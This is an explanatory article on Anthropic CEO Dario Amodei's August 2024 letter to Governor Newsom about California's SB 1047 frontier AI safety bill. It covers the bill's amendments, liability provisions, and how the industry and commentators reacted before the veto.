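# Dario Amodei's August 2024 letter to Governor Newsom on California's AI safety bill, SB 1047

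## The bill, Anthropic's July conditions and the August amendments

On 21 August 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom of California about SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most expensive AI models. Anthropic (2024) wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that it was not certain of this. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

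Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 as the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. ("Frontier" models are the largest and most capable at a given time.) Wiener and the legislature's committees rewrote the bill many times. Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude models, describes itself as an AI safety and research company. It asked for fifteen changes to the bill in July, and in his letter Amodei evaluated the version that followed in August.

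### The bill before August

In July, Anthropic was responding to the 3 July version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The bill applied to "covered models". Until 2027, these were models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, using computing power that cost more than $100 million at market prices. A developer could also create a covered model by fine-tuning an existing one (training it further on additional data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. From 2027, a new state regulator could change the operation thresholds, but the $100 million figure would change only with inflation.

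The purpose of the bill was to prevent "critical harm", and the definition had four branches:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model gave precise instructions for the attack;
- the same level of casualties or damage from a model acting with little human oversight, in a way that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it;
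- "other grave harms" of comparable severity.

The last branch is the catch-all that Anthropic wanted removed. Harm from information that people could already get elsewhere did not count.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to put cybersecurity protections in place, build the ability to shut the model down, and write a safety and security protocol (SSP), its plan for managing the risk that the model would cause or enable critical harm. Under the July text, following the SSP had to give "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the SSP had to specify the tests and results that would provide that assurance. The bill defined "reasonable assurance" only as less than full or practical certainty. A developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and from 2028 it would have to hire an outside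 auditor every year.

Under the bill, developers would send much of their reporting to a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division. According to a June analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), the Division would review developers' yearly certifications, advise the Attorney General on possible violations, accredit auditors, publish anonymized safety reports and charge fees to cover its costs. A five-member Board of Frontier Models would supervise it.

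The committee also described two sets of duties beyond the developers' safety plans. Operators of very large computing clusters would have to follow know-your-customer rules. If a customer bought enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator would have to establish who the customer was, how it was paying and whether it meant to train such a model. Cluster operators and model developers would also have to publish uniform price schedules.

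The Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labor, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones. The state could collect these penalties even if nobody had been hurt, and this "pre-harm enforcement" became Anthropic's main complaint.

### The July letter

Anthropic (2024) set out its conditions on 23 July in a "Support if Amended" letter to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Hank Dempsey, the company's state and local policy lead, signed it. Anthropic stated in the letter that it did not support the bill in its current form.

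Anthropic wrote that AI systems would probably become capable of catastrophic harm in the near future, and that private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage the risk. It wanted to keep what it called the bill's "safety core", the ideas that frontier companies should have some plan like an SSP, that the public should get honest information about how those plans work, and that companies should have a reason to make them effective. Anthropic already had such a plan, its Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it tests each generation of models for dangerous capabilities and tightens its precautions when a model crosses a risk threshold.

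Anthropic based its first objection on its experience with that policy. Its leaders, including Amodei, had spent months drafting it, and the first product launch under it still exposed many ambiguities. Anthropic reasoned that if the people who wrote the industry's first such policy had trouble applying it, a state agency writing standards for everyone could easily be wrong about what prevents a catastrophe. Developers would then spend money complying with rules that did little good. The company accepted that enforcement before harm might suit a mature industry with known best practices, but it thought AI safety was still a research field.

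Second, Anthropic objected to the agencies themselves. It said the Frontier Model Division would have a broad, vague mandate and no experience building frontier models, and that many stakeholders reasonably feared the division's decisions might hurt startups and independent developers as well. Third, Anthropic objected to provisions that it said had no major benefit for reducing catastrophic risk, including the pricing rules, parts of the labor law provisions and the know-your-customer rules. It said the know-your-customer rules duplicated federal requirements.

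In place of pre-harm enforcement it proposed a deterrence approach in three parts:

1. Every company developing models that cost more than $100 million to train must publish an SSP, but the state does not prescribe or enforce its contents.
2. Before any harm, the state acts only to make sure companies publish their SSPs and do not misrepresent whether they follow them.
3. If a catastrophe happens, and a company's SSP fell short of best practice in a way that materially contributed to it, the company shares liability, even if someone else misused the model.

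The third part is the most important, and Anthropic defended it by comparing AI developers with laptop manufacturers. Courts would not hold a laptop manufacturer responsible when a terrorist uses one of its laptops to plan an attack, because the manufacturer has no realistic way to stop it. An AI developer can in principle train its model to refuse, so Anthropic argued that the developer has a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps against it. The proposal would strengthen existing tort law, under which people recover damages for wrongful harm, and SSPs would serve as public evidence of what each company considered reasonable care. Anthropic added that the approach should appeal to honest skeptics, who could decline to guard against risks they did not believe in, at their own peril.

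Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and supported the bill, argued in *Guide to SB 1047* (2024) that after a large enough catastrophe, a penalty may come too late to help anyone, and the developer may be unable to pay for the damage. A company that expects to go bankrupt either way has less reason to fear additional liability. However, Anthropic's detailed list of amendments allowed the state to act before harm against "imminent, catastrophic risks to public safety", an exception that the three-part summary leaves out.

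Anthropic ended the letter by saying that it was "committed to supporting the bill if all of our proposed amendments are made", but that it "may or may not support the bill" if the committee accepted only some of them.

### The August amendments

The Appropriations Committee passed the bill by 11 votes to 3 on 15 August, with a package of amendments that Wiener's side announced the same day. According to the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy (2024), the Assembly formally amended the text on 19 August. Amodei's letter followed on 21 August, and the Assembly amended the bill again on 22 August.

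The table compares Anthropic's six major and nine minor requests with the final text, which the California Legislature (2024) passed at the end of August. "Granted" means that the final text does substantially what Anthropic asked.

| Anthropic's request | Rank | Result | What the final text does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit action before harm to a missing or unfollowed SSP, false statements about it, and imminent catastrophic risk | Major | Partly granted | Fines on developers for safety violations require harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The Attorney General can still seek an injunction for any violation, and the bill still lists what an SSP must contain. |
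| Make the quality of the SSP a factor in judging "reasonable care" | Major | Granted | Courts weigh four factors, including the SSP's quality and whether the developer followed it. |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division and leave the Government Operations Agency (GovOps) only the power to raise the model thresholds | Major | Partly granted | The Division is gone. GovOps updates the operation counts, but also issues safety guidance and binding audit rules. The Board grows from five members to nine. |
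| Delete the uniform pricing rules | Major | Granted | Section 22605 is gone. |
| Delete the know-your-customer rules | Major | Refused | Section 22604 remains. |
| Protect whistleblowers only when they report false statements or breaches of the SSP | Major | Refused | Employees may also report other breaches of the developer's safety duties, and unreasonable risks of critical harm even where the employer has broken no law. |
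| Expect less precision and reproducibility in descriptions of tests | Minor | Partly granted | The SSP names a testing procedure instead of specific tests and results. Before release, developers must still record their tests in enough detail for others to replicate them. |
| Remove a possible catch-22 that would bar outside testing of an untested model | Minor | Granted | The duties that precede use no longer apply to training or "reasonable evaluation". |
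| Remove criminal penalties and terms such as "perjury" | Minor | Granted | A signed statement of compliance replaces certification under penalty of perjury. |
| Exclude US military and intelligence operations from "critical harm", and delete the catch-all | Minor | Refused | The catch-all remains and the definition has no military exclusion. A separate clause lifts duties that strictly conflict with a federal contract. |
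| Publish a redacted SSP and keep a copy for five years, in place of filing with the Division | Minor | Granted | Developers publish a redacted SSP and keep the full one until five years after the model leaves use. The Attorney General gets the redacted copy and can demand the full one. |
| Take contractors out of the whistleblower rules | Minor | Partly granted | Contractors can rely on the developer's internal reporting process, but still may not silence or punish employees who report. |
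| Treat a fine-tuned model as new only above $10 million or 10 percent of the original's cost, whichever is greater | Minor | Partly granted | The bill adds a $10 million minimum to the operation count. It has no 10 percent rule. |
| Replace deletion of a model's weights with "full securing", meaning a few heavily protected copies survive | Minor | Partly granted | The remedies no longer mention deletion. They do not mention full securing either, and courts may order any relief they think appropriate. |
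| Extend the deadline for reporting safety incidents from 72 hours to 15 days | Minor | Refused | The deadline is still 72 hours. |

One of the largest changes, which has no row of its own in the table, was that "reasonable care" replaced "reasonable assurance" throughout the bill, as Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Reasonable care, the ordinary standard in negligence cases, is the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation. A developer now had to show that it had behaved sensibly given what it could foresee, rather than that its SSP gave assurance about the outcome. Anthropic had complained about the old phrase in July but hadn't listed the change among its requests, though its proposed liability clause already used "reasonable care".

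The new factors tie that standard to the SSP much as Anthropic had suggested. A court would consider the quality of the SSP, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. All four were "relevant but not conclusive", so the quality of the SSP alone would not decide whether a developer had met the standard.

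The amendments made fines much harder to impose, which Mowshowitz called a "huge change" and a big compromise, but they loosened the conditions for injunctions, which are court orders to do something or stop doing it. The Assembly committee's June analysis had described injunctions and deletion orders as available only in response to harm or an imminent threat. The final text lets the Attorney General seek an injunction for a violation without that condition. Calvin explained that general California law would still limit injunctions, since courts there grant them only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. That limit lies outside the bill, however, and a company's lawyers would have to predict how a judge might apply it to a kind of harm that no court had yet seen.

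The amendments removed the Division, but GovOps kept what Calvin called the Division's three most important responsibilities: updating the compute thresholds, issuing safety guidance and writing rules for auditors. In July Anthropic had objected to requiring developers to "consider" guidance that no agency had yet written. The final bill still required developers to consider guidance from GovOps and federal bodies, though they did not have to follow it.

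Anthropic got none of what it wanted on the know-your-customer rules. Mowshowitz responded to the charge that they duplicated federal rules by noting that the federal version rested on an executive order from President Biden, which he gave roughly even odds of disappearing within months, leaving nothing to duplicate. Anthropic also wanted 15 days to report incidents instead of 72 hours because, in its experience of deploying models, the shorter deadline would mostly distract the people trying to deal with the incident. Mowshowitz was unpersuaded, since 72 hours is a common period for reporting cybersecurity breaches. The clock in the final bill started once a developer had enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, so a company could not wait until it was sure.

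The legislature granted less of Anthropic's fine-tuning request than it appears. The fine-tuning threshold determines whether the company that trained a model or the one that modified it is responsible for the modified version. A model trained from scratch had to cost more than $100 million to come under the bill, so 10 percent of its cost was always more than $10 million, and the percentage would always have set the threshold under Anthropic's formula. For a $1 billion model, the threshold would have been $100 million of fine-tuning. The legislature left it at $10 million, together with the operation count.

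FastDemocracy lists an amendment on 22 August but does not describe it. The amendment seems to have left the clauses that matter for Amodei's letter unchanged. Mowshowitz quoted long passages of the amended bill, and stray struck-out words from the July version show that he was copying from the 19 August print. His quotations of the penalties, injunctive relief, the reasonable-care factors and the definition of critical harm match the text that the legislature finally passed. The know-your-customer rules, the 72-hour deadline and the GovOps audit powers also appear in both. The only difference in the clauses he quoted that could matter is in the passage on testing derivative models, where his copy has the words "do not" and the final text omits them. That could be a drafting correction or another struck-out phrase that he failed to delete.

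### "Halfway" or 75 percent

In the August letter, Anthropic described the amended bill as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". Mowshowitz objected to "halfway". By his count, Anthropic had won three of its six major requests, mostly won two and lost one, the know-your-customer rules. He counted five of the nine minor requests as granted, three as partly granted and one, the incident deadline, as refused. Weighting the requests by importance, he estimated that Anthropic had got at least 75 percent of what it asked for.

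Some of the gap comes from different readings of individual clauses. Mowshowitz found only two refusals, so he must have treated the whistleblower and critical-harm requests as at least partly granted. Anthropic's August letter lists the breadth of the whistleblower protections among the issues the amendments had not addressed, and the final text supports this, because the relief for contractors answered a different request. The definition of critical harm kept the catch-all and did not gain the military exclusion. The table above lists five requests as granted, six as partly granted and four as refused. With half a point for each partial grant, that is 8 out of 15, or 53 percent. Mowshowitz's count, scored the same way, comes to 70 percent before any weighting.

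Weighting the changes by importance pushes his figure higher. Removing most fines before harm occurs, adding the liability factors and dropping the Division changed the bill far more than a reporting deadline did, and Anthropic got all or much of what it wanted on each of them. A supporter of the bill who regretted some of those concessions would naturally count them as large.

The two were also measuring different things. Mowshowitz was estimating the share of Anthropic's requests that had succeeded, while Anthropic was placing the amended bill between the original and its own proposed version. Some of the August changes took the bill further from Anthropic's version. Yearly audits now began in 2026 instead of 2028, and the state's rules for auditors, previously just guidance, became binding. A count of granted requests would miss these changes, but they mattered to a company whose main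 worry was that state officials would define good safety practice too early. Anthropic never published a calculation behind "halfway", and the word may have been no more than a rough impression. It describes the text well but understates how much Anthropic had gained on its central demand, an end to large fines before harm had occurred.

Anthropic had promised to support the bill only if it got every amendment. It plainly did not get them all, whatever the percentage, so in August it was free to endorse the bill, oppose it or do neither.

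## What the letter argued

Anthropic told Newsom that it was not certain of its favorable view of the amended bill and still found some parts "concerning or ambiguous". The rest of the letter set out pros and cons to help him decide, then some general principles for regulating frontier AI. Newsom had time to consider them because the bill did not reach him until 9 September, according to the bill-tracking site LegiPlex.

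Amodei wrote that SB 1047 addressed "real and serious concerns" about catastrophic risk. He said Anthropic's work with experts on biological and cyber defense pointed to serious misuse of AI in the coming years, perhaps "in as little as 1-3 years". He discussed only misuse by people and did not repeat Anthropic's July warning that AI systems might act autonomously in destructive ways, which the bill's definition of critical harm covers.

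### The cost of compliance

Amodei thought the bill's burden was probably manageable for companies like Anthropic, given the importance of preventing catastrophic misuse. The bill's thresholds largely limited it to big developers, and the August amendments had greatly reduced Anthropic's fear that it would hold back innovation.

Anthropic had some evidence for this. By July it had applied its own Responsible Scaling Policy to two major product launches, and it considered the work reasonable for any company that could afford to train a covered model. A developer without such a policy would have had more to do, and Amodei did not estimate the cost for any developer. The yearly audits were the most obvious new expense. Mowshowitz cited a thinly traded prediction market that gave an 81 percent chance that a developer could get an audit for less than $500,000, which is at most half a percent of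 the cost of training a covered model.

### Three benefits

The first benefit Amodei listed was that the bill would require every covered developer to adopt a safety and security protocol (SSP) and be honest about it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already had similar frameworks, but some companies had none and others were vague about theirs. Nothing prevented a company from misleading the public about its plan or its test results. Amodei saw "very little downside" in requiring honesty and some kind of SSP, with the details left to each company.

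The final text gave companies less freedom, and the public less information, than this suggests. SB 1047 listed nine requirements for a safety and security protocol (SSP), such as describing when the developer would shut a model down and how its tests dealt with later modifications. Developers had to publish redacted copies of the SSP and of each audit report, but they only had to keep records of their detailed test results. The ban on misleading statements about an SSP covered only statements that already violated other state law. Even so, outsiders could have checked a company's conduct against a written plan.

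Amodei also expected the bill to deter harm. It would clarify that a developer may share responsibility for foreseeable harm that someone else does with its model, and it would tie the developer's liability to the quality of its SSP, so a poor plan would increase the company's legal risk. The bill would also void contracts that shifted this liability to customers and let courts look past corporate structures set up to avoid it.

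Some opponents replied that negligent developers were already liable under the common law. Mowshowitz agreed, but he expected the SSP to give courts something concrete to judge a developer by, and the bill gave the Attorney General clear standing to sue.

The last benefit was a push for safety research. In July, Anthropic had argued against detailed rules because the field was young. Amodei argued that this was also a reason to make companies invest in safety science, instead of only in more powerful models. The pressure would come from the liability factors, since a better test at one company would make its rivals' plans look worse in court. The comparison could also protect a company with a weak plan, because the plan would look normal if its rivals' plans were weak too.

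### A worked example

Suppose a developer spends $200 million on computing power to train a covered model. The developer writes a weak safety and security protocol, publishes it and follows it faithfully. In 2026, criminals use the model to get precise instructions that an ordinary person could not have found elsewhere, and they use those instructions to attack a power grid. The attack causes $600 million in damage, enough to count as a critical harm.

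Following the SSP would not have put the developer in the clear. The bill required the plan itself to contain protections that amounted to reasonable care, and it separately banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk. If a court found that the developer had breached these duties, section 22606 of the bill would give the Attorney General these remedies:

| Remedy | Before the attack | After the attack |
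|---|---|---|
| Penalty for a first violation (10 percent of compute cost) | Nothing, unless the violation is an imminent risk or threat to public safety; then up to $20 million | Up to $20 million |
| Penalty for a later violation (30 percent) | The same condition; then up to $60 million | Up to $60 million |
| Injunction | Available, for example to make the developer fix its SSP or withdraw the model | Available |
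| Damages | No loss to recover yet | Up to the $600 million loss, and possibly punitive damages |
| Attorney's fees | Available | Available |

For a first violation with full damages, the developer would owe $620 million before fees and any punitive damages. The fine is only about 3 percent of that, so most of the deterrence comes from the damages. People who suffered losses could also sue on their own, because the bill left other laws in place.

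The quality of the safety and security protocol (SSP) matters most when a court decides whether the developer took reasonable care. The developer would point out that it had followed its protocol. The Attorney General would reply that the protocol was poor, that competitors had better ones and that the developer had barely investigated the risk of cyberattacks. If the court sided with the developer, the developer would not be liable for failing to take reasonable care.

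The developer would have another defense against the fine. The penalty clause applies to a violation that "causes" harm to people or property, while the definition of critical harm also includes harm that a model "materially enabled". The developer could argue that the criminals, rather than its violation, caused the damage.

Anthropic's July proposal would have produced a similar result after the attack, but a different one before it. Because the developer had published its SSP, followed it and told the truth about it, the state could not have acted on the SSP's weakness unless a catastrophe was imminent. Under the amended bill, the Attorney General could at least ask a court to intervene.

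### Three concerns

Amodei gave the most space to GovOps and the audits, which he thought might bring back some of the pre-harm enforcement that Anthropic had opposed. GovOps would write the rules for the yearly audits, but developers would not have to adopt the auditor's recommendations. Auditors would check whether developers had met duties that included "reasonable care", so a private firm would give a yearly opinion on a question that courts usually answer after an accident. Anthropic's best understanding was that this would not cause unnecessary pre-harm enforcement, but it worried that the audits would lose their focus on safety if the state implemented the system poorly.

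The bill's text supports both the reassurance and the worry. GovOps could write audit rules only to ensure the "integrity, independence, efficiency, and effectiveness" of the process, which gave it no obvious power to dictate safety measures. But auditors had to list every violation they found, and the Attorney General could demand the full report and use it to seek an injunction. Audits would begin in January 2026, while GovOps had until January 2027 to issue its rules, so the first auditors might have had little guidance beyond their profession's best practices.

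Amodei was also concerned that the Attorney General could seek injunctions before any harm occurred. He considered this power much narrower than the old penalties but "still a vector for overreach". Calvin was more reassuring, and described the bar for an injunction under existing California law as "high but reachable when truly necessary".

Calvin's description fits an ordinary lawsuit, but the state has an advantage when it sues. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), Chief Justice Bird of the California Supreme Court considered when a government body should get a preliminary injunction, a temporary order in effect while a case is pending. The county was enforcing an ordinance that specifically provided for injunctions. According to Severson, a California law firm, the case established that if the government will probably win, the court presumes that the harm to the public outweighs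 the harm to the defendant. To overcome that presumption, the defendant must show that the order would cause it grave or irreparable harm.

SB 1047 also provided for injunctions, so the Attorney General could probably have relied on this rule. A developer might have overcome the presumption if the order meant stopping an expensive training run. Some California statutes make injunctions even easier for the state to obtain. Under one, reproduced on FindLaw, the state does not have to allege irreparable damage at all, but SB 1047 had no such clause. Anthropic's concern therefore had more substance than Calvin's summary suggests, although the Attorney General would still have had to persuade a judge that the developer was probably breaking the law.

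The remaining issues were the know-your-customer rules, the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and the whistleblower protections, which Amodei called "overly expansive" and open to abuse. Calvin listed narrower duties for contractors among the August changes. These reduced those firms' paperwork but left the whistleblower protections broad. The protections covered even unpaid advisers who helped assess the risk of critical harm, and they applied to reports about models too small for the rest of the bill to cover.

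In July Anthropic had warned that broad whistleblower protections could lead to spurious complaints that leaked its intellectual property. The bill reduced that risk by protecting only reports to the Attorney General, the Labor Commissioner or the developer itself. *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the July letter, questioned whether a company should be able to stop employees from warning the Attorney General when they had reasonable cause to fear a catastrophe. The post suggested limiting the damage from mistaken reports instead.

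Amodei thought all these burdens would likely be manageable if the executive branch implemented the bill judiciously. He urged the state to concentrate on catastrophic risks and not to "commandeer" the bill for unrelated goals. Newsom could have promised some of this himself, but not on behalf of the Attorney General, whom Californians elect separately. GovOps is part of the governor's administration, and he would have appointed five of the nine members of the board approving its rules.

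Amodei did not say how much weight he gave each of the pros and cons. He did not estimate how much the bill would reduce the chance of a catastrophe, or how much a badly run audit system would cost. Newsom could see which way Anthropic leaned, but he could not tell which concerns would have changed the company's position if they had been somewhat more serious.

### Rules for a fast-moving field

Amodei wrote the second half of the letter with later bills in mind as well as SB 1047. He thought the main dilemma in regulating AI came from the speed of progress. Some regulation was urgent because the technology would soon pose serious risks. But methods for reducing those risks were changing as fast as the technology, so detailed rules might soon be out of date. He believed this dilemma helped explain why AI experts disagreed about the bill.

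Amodei favored "very adaptable" regulation. A state could rely on outside auditors, shape companies' incentives without prescribing their behavior, or require a safety process without dictating its contents. SB 1047 did some of each, which may be why Amodei could lean toward it despite his complaints. His concern about the bill's audits was the state's role in directing them, which is compatible with his support for outside auditors.

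Amodei thought detailed, prescriptive rules might make sense once best practices were better established, as they often do in mature industries such as aerospace and automobiles. He wrote that this could happen "perhaps in as little as 2-3 years", which would be August 2026 to August 2027 at the earliest. He also forecast that serious misuse of AI could come in as little as one to three years, or from August 2025. In both cases he was saying how soon something might happen, without predicting that it would happen by then. Together, the forecasts allow for a period when AI is already dangerous but detailed rules are still premature.

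A commenter on the LessWrong post argued that if very powerful AI was two or three years away, and a government needed that long to build an agency, the government had to start at once. Amodei's letter does not address this timing problem. He wanted prescriptive rules to remain possible, but he did not say who would acquire the expertise to write them.

Amodei accepted that catastrophic risks were in theory a national security matter, which the federal government might handle best, but he supported state action because he feared that Congress would not act in time. He wrote that California could still draw on federal expertise, for example by using guidance from the AI Safety Institute at NIST, the federal standards agency. The amended bill already required GovOps to keep its own guidance consistent with the institute's.

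He ended with three elements that he considered essential to any law on frontier models:

- Transparent safety and security practices. The public and lawmakers had no way to check whether companies followed their plans or what their tests had found. Amodei cared about the result and was open to different ways of getting it.
- Incentives to make the plans effective. With transparency alone, a company could publish a very weak plan and face nothing worse than public disapproval. Stronger liability, private regulators or the regulation of insurance could supply a harder incentive.
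- As little collateral damage as possible. The worst outcomes for the field included the public coming to associate the prevention of catastrophes with "burdensome or illogical rules".

Amodei linked to a paper on private regulators co-written by Jack Clark, who was from his own company. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) argued that governments lack the technical skill to turn their goals into workable rules for AI, and that voters cannot hold an industry to account for the political choices it makes when it sets its own standards. They proposed that the government decide what outcomes it wants and license private regulators that can achieve them. Companies would have to hire one of these regulators. The regulators would compete to find better methods, and the government would check their results. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*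 (2025) later drew on the idea for a scheme in which private bodies write standards and tests for frontier developers.

Hadfield and Clark expected private regulators to write requirements, monitor companies and penalize violations, all of which can happen before a disaster. Amodei offered this approach as one possible incentive, which showed that Anthropic could accept some enforcement before harm occurs.

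### Whether deterrence is enough

Another commenter on the LessWrong post objected, as Mowshowitz did, that the first catastrophe might be too large for deterrence to work. In the commenter's example, a developer with $5 billion can pay for $1 billion of damage, so liability gives it a proper reason to be careful. But if its model contributes to a $400 billion catastrophe, it can pay for only a little over 1 percent of the damage.

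A developer cannot lose more than it has, which weakens its incentive to take precautions. Suppose a precaution would reduce the chance of the $400 billion catastrophe by one in a thousand. It would be worth $400 million to society on average but save the developer only $5 million in expected liability, so a company that looked only at its liability would refuse to spend $10 million on it. The commenter preferred penalties for creating the risk, like those nuclear plants face for unsafe practices even when no accident follows. Someone else suggested compulsory insurance, one of the mechanisms Amodei mentioned. Insurance would help if insurers could price the risk accurately and survive the claims.

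Anthropic favored deterrence because it believed that AI companies were better placed than most others to learn which precautions work. It therefore thought the state would do better to reward good outcomes than to prescribe methods. Anthropic had warned in July that fixing rules too early might lock the industry into poor practices.

These are good reasons to let companies write their own SSPs, but weaker reasons to stop the state from challenging a plainly inadequate plan. Amodei did not address the possibility that a developer could cause more damage than it could pay for. The amended bill's main protection against this was the injunction power, which he listed as a concern. Mowshowitz valued the Attorney General's ability to still go to court early if the danger was serious enough.

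The two also disagreed about why the bill had so many opponents. Amodei partly blamed its supporters, who he said had underrated the need to limit collateral damage "until very late in the process". Mowshowitz blamed a dishonest, well-funded campaign, led by Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, to spread false claims about the bill. He cited an informal survey in which only about a quarter of respondents were confident that the state could not lower the $100 million threshold.

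Amodei wrote "in part", so both explanations may be right. The rules on uniform pricing support his explanation, since they had nothing to do with catastrophes and even Mowshowitz welcomed their removal. But untidy drafting does not explain the confusion over the threshold, because the July text already prevented the regulator from changing the $100 million figure.

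## How the letter was read, and the veto

Anthropic did not want people to read the letter as an endorsement. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, introduced it online as a view of the bill's costs and benefits. He thought SB 1047 was divisive partly because it was an attempt to settle questions with few obvious answers, such as how to make companies build in safety without stifling them, and what role auditors and government bodies should play. Anthropic kept to this position after the Assembly passed the bill, when it answered The Verge's request for comment only by pointing to the letter, according to a copy of the article on TechYes.

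Nidumolu's Reuters report, *Anthropic says California AI bill's benefits likely outweigh costs*, kept to Amodei's own wording and quoted his doubts. Some other coverage was less careful. Axios' *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world* (2024) described the letter as "cautious support". Campus Technology used the same phrase in its headline, *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation*, and its first sentence said Anthropic had announced its support, though with some reservations.

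In everyday language, "cautious support" fairly describes the view that a bill will probably do more good than harm. But in Sacramento "support" is also a formal position that organizations take on bills, and in July Anthropic had promised its support only if the legislature made every change the company asked for. Someone who saw only the headlines could have concluded that the legislature had made them all.

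### How far Anthropic moved

In July Anthropic wrote that it "does not support" the bill as it was then written. In August it wrote that the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs. The July statement was about whether the company would support the bill, and the August statement was about whether the bill would do more good than harm. In July Anthropic had said only that the old bill had substantial drawbacks, not that it would do more harm than good. So it is hard to say exactly how far the company moved, but there are three plausible explanations of the change.

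The simplest reading is that Anthropic applied the same standards to an amended bill. The August amendments had addressed most of its main complaint, which was about enforcement before harm occurred, and Amodei's remaining worries about audits and injunctions concerned the pre-harm enforcement still in the bill. The July letter had also left Anthropic free to decide its position if lawmakers made only some of its changes, which allowed for a favorable opinion without an endorsement.

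Anthropic may also have softened its position. The legislature had refused two of Anthropic's major requests, on the know-your-customer rules and whistleblowers, and in August Amodei listed both under "miscellaneous other issues" that the state could probably keep manageable. Either Anthropic had come to care less about them or it had asked for more than it needed in July, as negotiators often do. Anthropic did not say in the July letter which changes it could do without, so the letter doesn't show which explanation is right.

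A less friendly explanation is that Anthropic won changes to the bill in the legislature, then withheld the support those changes had earned. Mowshowitz was grateful for the letter but thought its details were favorable enough to justify a full endorsement. Anthropic did not break its promise, but the promise gave legislators a poor incentive. If they granted fourteen of the fifteen requests, Anthropic would still have no obligation to support the bill, and the company alone would decide whether they had done enough.

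The first explanation best fits the central issue of enforcement, though there was probably some softening on the smaller issues. The complaint about withheld support is fair as a criticism of how Anthropic bargained. The company could endorse a bill plainly when it wanted to, as it did a year later for SB 53, the bill that followed SB 1047 (Anthropic, 2025).

### The other companies

OpenAI came out against the bill the same week. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, sent Wiener a four-page letter arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier models because they affect national security and American competitiveness. Amodei had agreed that catastrophic risks might in theory be best handled federally, so the two companies mainly disagreed about whether California should wait for Congress. Mowshowitz complained that OpenAI had not named a single provision it wanted to change.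 OpenAI did support another California AI bill, AB 3211, on labeling AI-generated content.

Google and Meta had raised concerns in letters to Wiener. According to Nidumolu, Meta said the bill threatened to make California unfavorable for developing and deploying AI. Google's parent company, Alphabet, was one of Anthropic's main backers, so Anthropic viewed the bill more favorably than one of its investors did.

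On 26 August, Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, posted that the bill was a "tough call" but that California should probably pass it (quoted in Fortune, 2024). Musk gave far less reasoning than Amodei but made a clearer recommendation, since Amodei never told Newsom to sign. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, joked that Musk had moved out of California and then supported a law that would hurt the state, although xAI was still based there.

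Some employees went further than their employers. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported on 9 September that around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed a statement supporting SB 1047. The signatories wrote that it was "feasible and appropriate" for frontier companies to test whether their models could cause severe harm and to put reasonable safeguards in place. They included xAI's head of legal and Jan Leike, who had co-led a safety team at OpenAI before joining Anthropic that May. Anthropic's staff could therefore endorse the bill publicly even though the company had not.

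### Praise, disappointment and a boycott

The bill's supporters were mostly delighted with the letter. Dan Hendrycks directed the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm co-sponsored the bill. He said that Anthropic had carefully explained the bill's "importance, urgency, and feasibility", but he passed over Amodei's list of concerns. Garrison Lovely, a journalist who covers AI, thought the letter might decide whether the bill became law. He argued that opponents would find it harder to predict disaster once a leading developer had said the law would be workable.

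Lovely's argument is a good one for large developers. Anthropic would have had to obey the law, so it had little reason to understate the burden, though unlike some rivals it already had a safety plan. But many opponents were worried about other people. The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, argued that developers of open models could not shut down copies that others had downloaded, and that the bill could freeze open-source AI at its 2024 level. Amodei did not discuss open models. Wiener had already changed the bill to address these concerns, and *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* (Zeff, 2024) reports him saying that those changes accommodated the needs of the open-source community.

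Zeff's headline also reflected a complaint from the other side, that Anthropic's advice had weakened the bill. Mowshowitz couldn't understand why a company that expected very powerful AI soon was so afraid of enforcement before any harm had occurred. He said he wished Anthropic were a company from which this letter would have been a disappointment. Witold Wnuk thought the bill was now so weak that it would give AI companies moral license to go ahead and deal with the consequences later. Mowshowitz disagreed and still considered it a good bill.

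Investors and founders who opposed the bill attacked Anthropic for saying anything favorable about it. One prominent opponent accused Anthropic of being behind the bill and called for a boycott in a post that received more than 600,000 views. Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, warned the company that "your API customers will notice how decelerationist you are", using an insult for people who want to slow down AI. API customers are businesses that pay to build products on Anthropic's models, and many are startups like those Y Combinator funds. Mowshowitz took Tan's warning as a threat to Anthropic's business. Brian Chau also opposed SB 1047, but he was uncomfortable with the hostility and warned his own side about purity spirals, in which members of a group compete to show the most extreme loyalty.

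Anthropic refused to support the bill in July, which does not fit the accusation that the company was behind it. Anthropic did have real influence on the text, which it used mostly to make the bill less strict.

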